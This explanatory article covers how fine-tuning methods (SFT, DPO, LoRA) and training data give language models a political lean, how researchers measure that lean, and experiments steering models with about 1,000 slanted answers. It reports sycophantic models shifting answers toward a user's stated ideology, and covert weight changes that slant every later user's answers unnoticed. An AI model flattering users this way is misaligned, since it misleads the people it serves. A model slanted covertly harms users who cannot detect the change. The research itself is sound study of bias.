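# Ideological steering of language models through fine-tuning and self-generated data

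## How a language model acquires a political lean

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next short piece. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Their answers to political questions tend to favour one side. A model's political lean is the average left or right position of its answers to such questions on a stated scale, whether or not the model holds any convictions.

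Ideological steering is any change to a model, intended or not, that moves its political lean in a consistent direction. One inexpensive way to steer a model is fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A few dozen to a few thousand examples can be enough, and the shift can extend to topics they never mention. A model can write the examples, even the model being trained. All of this relies on the same mechanisms that give an ordinary chatbot its default lean.

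### The stages of training

The first stage of training is pretraining. The developer collects an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, and gradually adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) so that it gets better at predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The resulting base model continues documents but does not reliably answer questions. Given a survey question, it may produce more survey questions instead of an answer.

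*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI turned its base model GPT-3 into an assistant. In the first step, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), contractors wrote good answers to prompts and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to reproduce them, using about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked alternative answers to some 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained a separate network, the reward model, to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. Finally, GPT-3 answered 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely. The ranking and reinforcement learning steps together are called preference training.

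A lean can enter at any of these points. Web text contains more of some opinions than of others, and the people who write and rank answers have opinions too. Ouyang and colleagues reported whose preferences shaped their model. They hired about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and usually only one of them judged each comparison. The researchers wrote the labelling instructions and settled edge cases in a shared chat room. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, whom the company had picked from a waitlist that began with its employees.

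### Supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization

The question "Should the government raise the minimum wage?" could be answered "Yes, low-paid workers need more to live on" (answer A) or "No, some employers would cut jobs" (answer B).

An SFT dataset meant to push a model left would pair the question with answer A. Training then minimises a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts the given answer:

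$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ of the answer, $y_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ assigns. If the opening "Yes" has a probability of 0.2, it adds 1.61 to the loss. Once training has raised the probability to 0.8, it adds 0.22. Answer B appears nowhere in the data, and it becomes less likely only because the probabilities of all possible answers must sum to one. The loss has no separate term for the opinion, so the same updates also teach the answer's length, tone and vocabulary.

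Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses both answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it as a shortcut through preference training. Reinforcement learning of the kind that OpenAI used maximises the reward $r$ minus a penalty, weighted by a constant $\beta$, for drifting away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model as SFT left it. The best possible solution to that problem has a known form: each answer's probability is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Solving for the reward gives $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends on the question alone. The usual statistical model of human choice, the Bradley–Terry model, needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers, so the extra term cancels. What is left is a loss that needs no separate reward model. Let $h(y)$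 measure how far training has moved the probability of an answer away from its value in the reference model, on a logarithmic scale:

$$h(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The loss for one pair of answers is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]\big)$$

and training averages it over the dataset. The preferred answer is $y_w$, the rejected one is $y_l$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose the dataset prefers answer A. At the start the model and the reference are identical, $h$ is zero for both answers, and the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of A and halves that of B, then with $\beta$ at 0.1 the loss drops to 0.626. Each update pushes A up and B down, hardest on the pairs that the model still orders wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found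 that without this weighting the model's output could degenerate.

Swapping the labels on A and B makes the same procedure move the model to the right. The two answers in a pair can also be matched in length and tone so that they differ mostly in opinion, a control that SFT doesn't offer.

### Why fine-tuning is cheap

Updating every weight of a large model takes far more hardware than running it. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, showed how to avoid most of that cost. The name stands for low-rank adaptation. A model's weights sit in large matrices, and LoRA leaves each original matrix $W_0$ as it is and adds the product of two thin ones:

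$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, with $r$ very small. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. Because $B$ starts at zero, the model at first behaves exactly as before. A square matrix in the largest GPT-3 has 12,288 rows and holds about 151 million numbers. With $r = 4$, $A$ and $B$ together hold about 98,000.

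On that model, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. The file of trained weights shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Anyone with the original model can load such a file, swap it for another, or merge it into the original weights, after which the model runs at its normal speed.

*LoRA Without Regret*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines, found in experiments that LoRA learns as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, provided that the added matrices cover all the layers of the network. LoRA fell behind when the data exceeded the capacity of the added weights, and in some runs when each update averaged over a large batch of examples. Even at $r = 1$, LoRA adds about 3 million trainable parameters to a model with 8 billion, so a few thousand political answers should fit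 easily.

### Changing the weights and writing a prompt

A user can slant a language model's answers without changing its weights. The user can tell the model to answer as a conservative would, or show it several questions with conservative answers before asking a new one, a method called few-shot prompting. The effect lasts only as long as the text remains in the prompt. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it affects the answers every later user gets, and nothing in the conversation reveals the change.

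Prompting was also less effective than fine-tuning in older models. According to Ouyang and colleagues, contractors preferred the answers of OpenAI's fine-tuned model to those of plain GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had examples in its prompt. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) studied political opinions by prompting models to answer 500 contentious survey questions like members of 22 American groups. Most models moved somewhat closer to the group they were prompted to imitate, but the gaps between groups remained. A model that matched liberals better than conservatives before the prompt generally still did so afterwards.

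### What "left" and "right" mean

In this research, "left" and "right" stand for sets of policy positions. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, treat support for a larger welfare state, environmental protection, an open foreign policy and a liberal society as left-leaning, and support for free markets or restrictive migration policy as right-leaning. They acknowledge that a single axis is a simplification and that their "neutral" category combines centrist texts with texts that have no political content. "Liberal" is also ambiguous, since it means left-wing in American surveys but free-market in the phrase "liberal economic policy".

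*Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that most of the work uses US categories. Santurkar and colleagues, for example, take their survey questions from the Pew Research Center's American panel, so they limit their conclusions to the United States. A position at the American centre may well be right of centre in another country.

Studies from elsewhere mostly report similar results. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) tested a set of open models on the 38 statements of the Wahl-O-Mat, a German state-run voting guide. All the models' answers aligned more with parties on the left of the Bundestag, and this alignment was stronger in the larger models. The language of the prompt also affects the results. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025), English prompts drew the most left-libertarian answers from every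 model, while Turkish, Slovenian and Romanian prompts drew answers nearer the centre or to its right, depending on the model. A statement that a model "leans left" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the language and the scale.

### The default lean and the base-model puzzle

Studies usually find that chat models lean left before anyone deliberately steers them. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 chat models, ten times each. Every test placed most of the models left of centre except the Nolan Test, which rated most of them as moderate. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) tested six newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found that all of them leaned left.

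Rozado also tested five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, and they scored close to the centre. This result started the argument about where the lean originates. If base models are neutral and chat models are not, the lean would seem to come from fine-tuning.

Rozado warned against treating the base models' centrist scores as evidence of moderate views, because incoherent answers that cancel out can also produce a centrist score. The base models gave no valid answer 42% of the time, compared with 11% for the chat models. The software that sorted replies into the tests' answer options agreed with Rozado's own reading in only 56% of the base-model cases he checked, compared with 93% for chat models. The base models' scores were also mostly indistinguishable from those of a simulated test-taker that picked answers at random, so their answers appeared incoherent rather than moderate.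 Rozado called the result suggestive but inconclusive.

Later work has moved away from the finding that base models are neutral. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), Rozado dropped the multiple-choice format and had models write policy recommendations for the United States. Base models leaned left too, though generally less than chat models. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) used few-shot prompting to avoid incoherent answers, since its base models gave no yes-or-no answers without examples. It compared Llama 3.1 and OLMo models before and after fine-tuning and found a small or moderate effect on most questions, though the direction flipped on a few, such as stay-at-home parenting. The 2024 result is best read as a failure of the test, which base models could not answer coherently.

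### Competing explanations

Training text is an obvious possible source of a model's political lean. Until recently, nobody had measured how much left- and right-leaning material training corpora contain, mainly because developers seldom publish them. Ceron and colleagues studied three model families with open training data, using language models to label between 145,000 and 474,000 documents from each corpus.

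| Corpus | Stage | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 (OLMo 3) | Pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| Dolmino 3 (OLMo 3) | Late pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 |
| RefinedWeb (Falcon 2) | Pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.3 |
| The Pile (Pythia) | Pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.6 |
| OLMo 3 SFT data | SFT | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
| OLMo 3 DPO data | DPO | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

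Every corpus leans left. The fine-tuning data contain less political content, but that content is much more one-sided. The labelling software missed left-leaning documents more often than right-leaning ones, so the true left-to-right ratios may be even higher.

The same team then compared the stance of each corpus on eight policy issues with the stance of the model trained on it. The average correlation was 0.88. For OLMo 3, it was at least 0.91 in the base model and reached 0.96 after SFT, which suggests that pretraining sets the direction and fine-tuning mostly sharpens it. This evidence is limited because each correlation rests on eight points, and only OLMo 3 has published data for both pretraining and fine-tuning. The pretraining corpora also agree with one another almost perfectly (0.96 on average), so a model would probably correlate nearly as well with a corpus it was not trained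 on. Ceron and colleagues say they have shown association, not cause.

A second explanation is that the lean comes mainly from the annotators. Santurkar and colleagues scored nine models from 2023 or earlier by how closely their answers matched those of American groups, with 1 as a perfect match. OpenAI's base model davinci matched liberals and very conservative people about equally, at 0.774 and 0.772. Its fine-tuned descendant text-davinci-003 scored 0.721 for liberals and 0.661 for very conservative people. OpenAI's tuned models best matched liberal, educated and well-off groups, which resembled the contractors OpenAI had described. But the company never released the data behind its commercial models, so the resemblance is only circumstantial evidence, and a tuned model from another firm, AI21 Labs, did not show the same change in scores.

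There is also evidence that a lean can appear even when annotators express no political preference. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) examined reward models, the networks that score answers during preference training. Open-source reward models rated left-leaning statements above right-leaning ones. The researchers also trained 12 reward models only to favour true statements over false ones, after removing explicitly political content from the data. Eleven of them showed the same lean, which a shortage of conservative annotators cannot easily explain.

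A language model may acquire a political lean because training rewards a manner of writing, and political positions come along with it. Astral Codex Ten's *How Do AIs' Political Opinions Change As They Get Smarter And Better-Trained?*, a blog essay on an early Anthropic study, makes this case. In that study, training on human feedback made models agree more with both liberal and conservative statements, but the increase was larger for liberal ones. The essay suggests that raters rewarded nice, helpful answers, and that the model generalised to answering every question, including political ones, as a nice, helpful person would. It calls this "just a theory". *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) makes the stronger claim that models with this sort of training are bound to lean left.

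Part of the measured lean may reflect sycophancy rather than a fixed disposition. Models often tell people what they seem to want to hear, and a model may take the typical person who gives it a political quiz for a left-leaning academic. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* tested this by varying the stated identity of the asker. Models gave more right-leaning answers when the asker was identified as a conservative Republican, and movement to the right outweighed movement to the left by a factor of eight. The models furthest left by default moved the most, which the study interprets as a sign of accommodation. This is weak evidence because the study covered only six models, and a model that starts further left also has more room to move right.

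Most of the recent evidence fits a mixture of these accounts, in which web text gives the model a mild tilt and fine-tuning strengthens it through some combination of slanted examples and rewards for a certain manner of answering. None of this evidence shows that companies intended the lean. Rozado cautions against reading his results as proof that they inject politics on purpose, and suggests that annotators' instructions or prevailing cultural norms could do it unnoticed. Separating the causes requires changing the political content of the training data, retraining, and checking whether the lean changes too. Ceron and colleagues leave that experiment to future work for pretraining corpora, but researchers have run it many times for fine-tuning, where it costs very little.

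## How political lean is measured

Showing that fine-tuning moved a model to the left or right requires measuring its political lean before and after training. Researchers use four main methods: political questionnaires, survey questions for which the public's answers are known, free-text answers scored by another model, and forced choices between two options. Results often differ between methods on where a model stands, but are more often consistent on which way it has moved.

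### Questionnaires

The best-known questionnaire is the Political Compass Test, an online quiz written for people. It has 62 propositions on the economy, personal values, wider society, religion, sex and the respondent's country, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents choose strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree, with no neutral option. The website uses an unpublished formula to turn the answers into two scores from −10 to +10, one running from economic left to right and the other from libertarian to authoritarian. To test a language model, researchers put each proposition into a prompt with the four options and submit the model's answers to the site.

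*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the test as a consistent measure for large comparisons. It concedes that fixed answer choices miss much of what a model would write freely, and it limits its conclusions to positions on the test.

### Survey questions with known answers

OpinionQA, the dataset that Santurkar and colleagues built, compares a model with real people. It contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew polls, along with the answers of 60 American demographic groups. The model does not have to write anything. The researchers read off the probability it gives each answer letter as the next token, set the refusal option aside, and rescale the rest to sum to one. They then compare this distribution with a group's answers:

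$$\mathcal{A} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left(1 - \frac{W(D_{\text{model}}(q),\, D_{\text{group}}(q))}{N-1}\right)$$

Here $Q$ is the set of questions, $N$ is the number of answer options, and $W$ is the Wasserstein distance. This distance is the least total movement of probability needed to turn one distribution into the other, counted in steps along the scale. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal", the first of four options, a model that puts all its probability on the second option is one step away and scores 0.67, while a model that puts it all on the fourth is three steps away and scores 0.

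A model's alignment with a group can also fall for reasons unrelated to political lean. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 typically put over 99% of its probability on a single answer, whereas members of real groups choose different answers. This helps explain why it scored lower than the base model davinci on alignment with both liberals and conservatives. Comparing two groups removes much of this problem. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) subtract a model's alignment with Republicans from its alignment with Democrats. For GPT-4.1, the result is 0.709 − 0.662 = +0.047, a slight Democratic lean.

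### Free answers and the bias score

People rarely talk to a chatbot in multiple-choice questions. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, therefore had models write free answers to questions on six political topics. GPT-4 then labelled each answer left, neutral or right. A model used in this way is called an LLM judge. The bias score is

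$$S = (\text{share of right answers}) - (\text{share of left answers})$$

It runs from −1, when every answer is left-leaning, to +1, when every answer is right-leaning. The shift is $S$ after fine-tuning minus $S$ before, so it can range from −2 to 2. For a model that answers 100 questions before and after training, the calculation might look like this:

| | Left | Neutral | Right | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
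| Before | 60 | 30 | 10 | −0.5 |
| After | 10 | 20 | 70 | +0.6 |

The shift is 0.6 − (−0.5) = 1.1, a large move to the right.

A score near zero can result from left and right answers that cancel out, as with the base models that Rozado tested, so the shares of left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral answers are worth reporting alongside $S$. When Chen and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B on immigration, 50.0% of its answers were left-leaning, 48.1% were right-leaning and only 1.9% were neutral, which gives an $S$ of −0.02. The test prompt asked for an answer with a distinct political perspective, which probably discouraged neutral replies.

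A model's starting score also limits how far fine-tuning can shift it. GPT-3.5 scored about −0.78 on economics before any tuning, so it could move at most 0.22 further left but 1.78 to the right. A bigger rightward shift is therefore not evidence that right-leaning data work better.

Scales also differ between studies. Graham and colleagues have a judge score each answer from 0 (right) to 1 (left), so a negative change is a move to the right. Their scale is half as long as that of $S$, so a change of −0.2 corresponds roughly to +0.4 in $S$.

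### Forced choices

Forced-choice questions can be scored without a judge. Graham and colleagues wrote 159 questions, each with one left-coded and one right-coded option, had the model reply with only a letter, and ran each question ten times. A short program matched and counted the letters.

The result of a forced-choice question still depends on how attractive the question writer made each option. Before fine-tuning, Google's open model Gemma 3 came out slightly left of centre when a judge scored its free answers (0.58, with 0.5 as the midpoint). In the forced choices, it picked the left-coded option only 39% of the time, which would put it on the right. Fine-tuning it on right-leaning economics answers moved both measures to the right, one by 0.04 and the other by 0.18.

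### Wording and forced answers

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) give the most thorough critique of the Political Compass Test in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* They found 12 earlier studies that had given the test to language models. Ten used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the four options, and only three did more to check robustness than repeat the same prompt.

The team first gave ten models the propositions and the four options without telling them to pick one. Three of the four GPT models gave no valid answers, and the fourth gave one. The most compliant model, a version of Mistral 7B, gave a valid answer 75.8% of the time. Of 100 invalid replies that the researchers read, 63 gave arguments for both sides and only 6 were refusals. Many of these replies were reasonable answers that the test cannot record.

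Forcing an answer worked on only some models. The researchers tried four increasingly insistent instructions, the last of which claimed that the user would lose a job and a grandmother would die. GPT-4 still gave almost no valid answers. The Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but stopped complying once the instructions included threats.

Small changes in wording moved the scores even when the model chose an answer. The team wrote ten versions of the opening question, for example asking for the model's "view" instead of its "opinion". Mistral's position ranged from (−3.6, −5.2) to (−6.0, −3.5), with the economic score first, and GPT-3.5's from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4). Both gaps are wider than the gap between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's own 2020 chart. The models ran at temperature zero, a setting that removes random variation, so the wording alone caused the differences.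 Both models stayed in the libertarian-left quadrant, which suggests that the test can detect a broad lean but not a small shift.

In their last experiment, Röttger and colleagues asked the models for free text, such as a blog post taking a clear stance on the proposition. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in multiple choice but mostly disagreed in free text on 19 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral did so on 23. Neither model showed the reverse on any proposition. This pattern looks more like a habit of agreeing with questionnaire items than a set of political views. Röttger and colleagues recommend testing models in the way people use them, varying the wording, and limiting claims to the setting tested.

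### Refusals

When a model refuses some questions, its score depends on how the refusals are counted. Suppose a model declines 90 of 100 questions and gives eight left-leaning and two right-leaning answers to the rest. $S$ is −0.6 if the researcher drops the refusals and −0.06 if they count as neutral. Suppose fine-tuning then only makes the model more willing to answer, and it gives 80 left-leaning and 20 right-leaning answers. The first method shows no shift, while the second shows a leftward shift of 0.54.

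Some models avoid taking a position in most of their replies to political statements. For *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) wrote 105 statements on American social and economic issues, which eight experts and peers reviewed. They asked six models how far they agreed with each statement, 105 times per statement. Untuned ChatGPT 3.5 avoided taking a position in 92.55% of its replies, and the small model Llama 3.2-1B did so in 55.02%. Versions tuned to be liberal or conservative did so in 0.42% to 12.56% of theirs.

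Their remedy is to measure avoidance and lean separately, using item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. In the first stage, the probability that a model avoids statement $i$ is

$$P_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_i(\theta - \beta_i)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the model's general tendency to avoid, $\beta_i$ is the tendency at which avoidance becomes an even bet, and $\alpha_i$ is how sharply the statement separates evasive models from willing ones. A second stage estimates left or right lean from the remaining answers.

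Wachter and colleagues, who describe their work as a pilot study, conclude that off-the-shelf models are less ideological than earlier studies claimed. Their evidence does not fully support this, because a model can decline to state an opinion and still write slanted summaries or advice. The comparison with fine-tuned models is also confounded. Those models avoided stating opinions less often, but they had also received a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) telling them to reflect partisan values, which may have contributed as much as the fine-tuning.

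### How far to trust an LLM judge

Chen and colleagues compared GPT-4's labels with those of three people. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was between 0.70 and 0.73. GPT-4 was much better at recognising partisan answers than neutral ones. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was 0.92 for left, 0.85 for right and 0.42 for neutral.

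The errors may also be lopsided. GPT-4 was instructed to write half of the study's training answers as left-leaning and half as right-leaning, and it later labelled them as a judge. On gender and sexuality, it labelled 97.6% of the left-leaning answers as left, but only 42.7% of the right-leaning ones as right and about half of them as neutral. A model that reproduced the right-leaning answers perfectly would therefore score only about +0.35 on that topic. Either GPT-4 wrote mild conservative answers or it read conservative answers as mild, and it is impossible to tell which from the labels alone.

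If a judge places every answer slightly too far left, the error cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, but an uneven error does not. A judge's sensitivity to style can also bias the difference, since a fine-tuned model might pick up stock phrases that GPT-4 recognises as partisan without changing its positions much. Chen and colleagues tested this possibility with questions from the Political Compass Test, scoring the answers once with the test's own formula and once with a different judge, Claude 3 Sonnet. The shifts still went in the expected directions.

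Agreement between judges and people is mixed in other studies. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.626 between the average ratings of three LLM judges and three human raters. The test was deliberately hard because it used 100 answers from the condition where the judges agreed least with one another. Judges do better on narrower tasks. When Röttger and colleagues asked GPT-4 only whether a text agreed with a given proposition, it matched human labels at least 99% of the time. The researcher already knows which side a proposition favours, so the judge does not have to give a political opinion.

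*Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of how models treat countries in international conflicts, shows how to check a judge. Its main judge was Claude Opus 4.5, which never scored models from its own developer because none of the models tested came from Anthropic. The main conclusions held after the researchers rescored everything with another developer's judge, masked the countries' identities, and had two people rate 50 pairs of answers without seeing the judges' scores. Graham and colleagues, by contrast, used GPT-4.1 to judge fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1, which is one reason their judge-free tests matter.

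### Signals about the user

Even a well-validated score describes how a model answers a particular person asking in particular words. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) introduced POLI-SHIFT, a dataset for measuring how much those details affect the answers. The team tested ten models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, on ten contentious topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. They took baseline questions from national election surveys and changed the vocabulary, the premise or the description of the user. They placed the answers on a five-point scale.

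Changing the vocabulary meant, for example, replacing "undocumented migrants" with "illegal immigrants". Between the two versions, answers moved an average of 0.74 points toward the side whose words the question used. Changing the premises had a larger effect, at 1.14 points. Vocabulary changes reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of matched pairs for the seven open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) and 4.2% for the three closed models. Nearly all of the closed models' reversals came from GPT-6 Luna. Some newer models are evidently much steadier than the ones Röttger and colleagues tested.

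The user descriptions combined political ideology, race, gender, age and education, but only stated ideology had a large effect. The gap between answers to a self-described liberal and a self-described conservative ranged from 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B. The team left Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite out of this comparison because it gave usable replies to only 59% of these prompts and failed more often when the user was conservative.

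Macmillan-Scott and colleagues acknowledge that contested terms are not exact synonyms, so some of the movement may be a sensible response to a different question. Either way, fine-tuning that makes a model more agreeable will look like a shift toward the side whose vocabulary the test questions use. Asking each question in both left-wing and right-wing vocabulary, and on behalf of both kinds of user, can separate a change in lean from a change in agreeableness.

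### Neutral training data can move the score

In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) asked what besides politics changes a model's result. They fine-tuned each of four small open models on eight datasets, one with political content and one without for each of four tasks, such as summarisation and question answering. They used ten prompt wordings and several text-generation settings, which produced 2,693 test results in total.

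Prompt wording and fine-tuning both changed the scores, while the generation settings made little difference. Whether the fine-tuning data were political had no significant effect. Across the 16 combinations of model and task, the social score shifted significantly in 15 cases after training on non-political data and in 13 after training on political data. The economic score shifted significantly in 11 cases for each type of data. The researchers repeated the analysis with another popular quiz, the 8 Values Test, and reached similar conclusions.

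Slanted data may still have a special effect. Kamal and colleagues chose their political datasets by subject rather than by side, and they counted any change in a score, whether or not it was in a predicted direction. Chen and colleagues used answers that all leaned one way, and the resulting shifts were mostly in that direction. The factor analysis does undermine weaker evidence, where researchers fine-tune a model, see its compass position change and attribute the change to the political content of the training data.

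### What a convincing demonstration needs

The first requirement is a control model, tuned on the same number of examples in the same format but without the slant. Graham and colleagues trained Gemma 3 on balanced answers to the same economics questions. By the judge's scores, the balanced version moved 0.06 to the right, while the version trained on right-leaning answers moved only 0.04, so those scores alone give no reason to attribute the shift to the slant. In the forced choices, the right-leaning version moved 0.18 and the balanced one 0.07. The difference of 0.11 is a better estimate of the slant's effect than the full 0.18. Balanced political answers may also lean left or right of the original model, so a second control tuned on non-political text is useful.

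The Gemma result also shows why one instrument is not enough. A good combination includes free answers, because they resemble real use, and at least one test that needs no judge. Questions without political content also help, because a large shift on them would point to a general side effect of training. Graham and colleagues included 46 such questions on hobbies, games and practical skills, and the tuned Gemma models moved by no more than 0.015 on them.

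Finally, the researcher has to sample enough answers. If $p_L$ and $p_R$ are the shares of left and right answers and the $n$ answers are independent, the standard error of the bias score is

$$\text{SE}(S) = \sqrt{\frac{p_L + p_R - S^2}{n}}$$

In the worked example, the standard error is about 0.07 both before and after training, so the shift of 1.1 has a 95% margin of error of roughly 0.18. With the same 100 answers, a shift of 0.1 would be indistinguishable from chance.

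Answers to the same question resemble one another, so asking ten questions ten times each does not produce 100 independent answers. Researchers can use repetition to measure how stable a model's answers to those ten questions are, but they need more questions to test whether the lean is general. Training also has a random element, so a small shift should reappear when the researcher repeats the fine-tuning with a different random seed.

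## Training on openly political answers

The simplest way to steer a model is to train it on political questions and the answers one side would give. In 2024, Chen and colleagues asked whether training on about 1,000 such answers would shift a model's political answers, and whether training on one topic would also shift its answers on others.

### The IDEOINST experiment

The team first built a dataset called IDEOINST. They started with OpinionQA's survey questions, between 37 and 165 for each of six topics: crime and guns, economy and inequality, gender and sexuality, immigration, race, and science. In each round, they gave GPT-4 five questions from the pool, had it write 20 new ones, and discarded any whose wording was too similar to an existing question. They stopped once each topic had at least 1,000 questions, about 6,000 in all.

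GPT-4 also wrote two short answers to every question, one from the left and one from the right, each implying its side without naming it. An annotator who knew American politics read 180 of these answers and called 13% neutral. Most of the others matched the intended side. The researchers published the questions but withheld the answers to keep people from using them to slant a model.

Each training run used answers from one side of one topic. Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, was trained on three passes through the answers, and GPT-3.5 on two, using OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Some questions, such as those about immigrants' wages, belong to two topics and would have spoiled the test of whether a political slant spreads from one topic to another. The team therefore used GPT-3.5 to flag every question that touched one of the other five topics and removed them from the training set.

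They then measured each tuned model's bias score (−1 is fully left, +1 fully right) on all six topics. These are the results for models trained on right-leaning answers about the economy or about immigration, worked out from the shares of left and right answers that the team published:

| Tested on | Llama-2-7B, untuned | Tuned on economy | Tuned on immigration | GPT-3.5, untuned | Tuned on economy | Tuned on immigration |
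|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime and guns | −0.06 | +0.48 | −0.25 | −0.11 | +0.83 | +0.64 |
| Economy | −0.66 | +0.88 | −0.18 | −0.78 | +0.94 | +0.62 |
| Gender | −0.78 | +0.08 | −0.08 | −0.85 | +0.45 | +0.40 |
| Immigration | −0.02 | +0.20 | +0.88 | −0.29 | +0.78 | +0.87 |
| Race | −0.83 | +0.39 | −0.19 | −0.82 | +0.70 | +0.53 |
| Science | 0.00 | +0.27 | −0.06 | −0.52 | +0.34 | +0.16 |

The scores on the training topic are the least informative, since the model had apparently already seen most of those questions. The other rows show cross-topic spread, meaning a shift on topics that the training data leave out. This spread was very large in GPT-3.5. After training on right-leaning answers about the economy, the model's score on race went from −0.82 to +0.70. Right-leaning data moved GPT-3.5's score by about 1.2 and Llama-2-7B's by about 0.5, averaged over every pairing of a training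 topic with a different test topic.

Llama's results are less consistent than the average suggests. Training on right-leaning answers about immigration moved it 0.20 to the left on guns, and training on right-leaning answers about guns did not change its immigration score. This is odd if the model was learning conservatism as a whole, because American conservatives usually hold both sets of views.

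Llama was also easier to push left than right. Its immigration score started almost exactly at zero, so it had equal room to move either way. Training on left-leaning answers about the other topics moved the score to between −0.74 and −0.82, while training on right-leaning ones moved it only to between −0.02 and +0.22. Llama's earlier training may have made right-leaning views unlikely and therefore harder to teach. The right-leaning data may also have been weaker, since GPT-4, the judge, had labelled many of its own conservative answers neutral.

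### How little data is enough

To see how the effect depends on the number of training answers, Chen and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on 100, 500 or all of the roughly 1,000 answers about gender and sexuality, then tested it on the economy, immigration and race.

With left-leaning data, 100 examples produced nearly all of the shift. They moved the model close to −1 on the economy and race and to about −0.7 on immigration, and 500 examples added little. With right-leaning data, 100 examples clearly moved the model to the right on the economy and race, and larger sets moved it further, with diminishing returns. The full right-leaning set brought it to +0.59 on the economy and +0.33 on race.

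Immigration was the exception. The first 100 right-leaning examples barely changed its score, and the full set only brought it to +0.22. Part of the reason may be that the training examples were about gender. GPT-4 had labelled fewer than half of the right-leaning gender answers as right-leaning, so a sample of 100 probably contained only about 40 that it would have labelled that way. This would also explain why 1,000 right-leaning answers about gender moved the model further right on the economy than on gender, where it ended at +0.34.

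A hundred examples can be enough, but the number needed depends on the direction, the topic and how plainly the examples take a side. This test covered only one small model and one training topic.

Real fine-tuning data are rarely all political, so the team also mixed the 1,000 gender answers with general-purpose examples from a public dataset called Alpaca. One mixture used 10,000 Alpaca examples. The other used all 52,000, so the political answers made up only about 2% of the total, but they still shifted the model substantially in the intended direction.

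Training on Alpaca alone moved the model to the left. Chen and colleagues suggest that the dataset has some ideological content. The fair baseline for the diluted models is therefore the Alpaca-only model. Using the untuned model as the baseline would overstate leftward effects and understate rightward ones.

The share of political examples fell to 2% because their number stayed at 1,000 while the rest of the dataset grew. The model still saw all of them, and few of the general examples are likely to have contradicted them. The experiment suggests that a developer can't rely on adding general examples to remove the effect of 1,000 slanted answers. It doesn't show whether 20 slanted answers among 1,000, also 2%, would have any effect.

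### Do larger models shift more?

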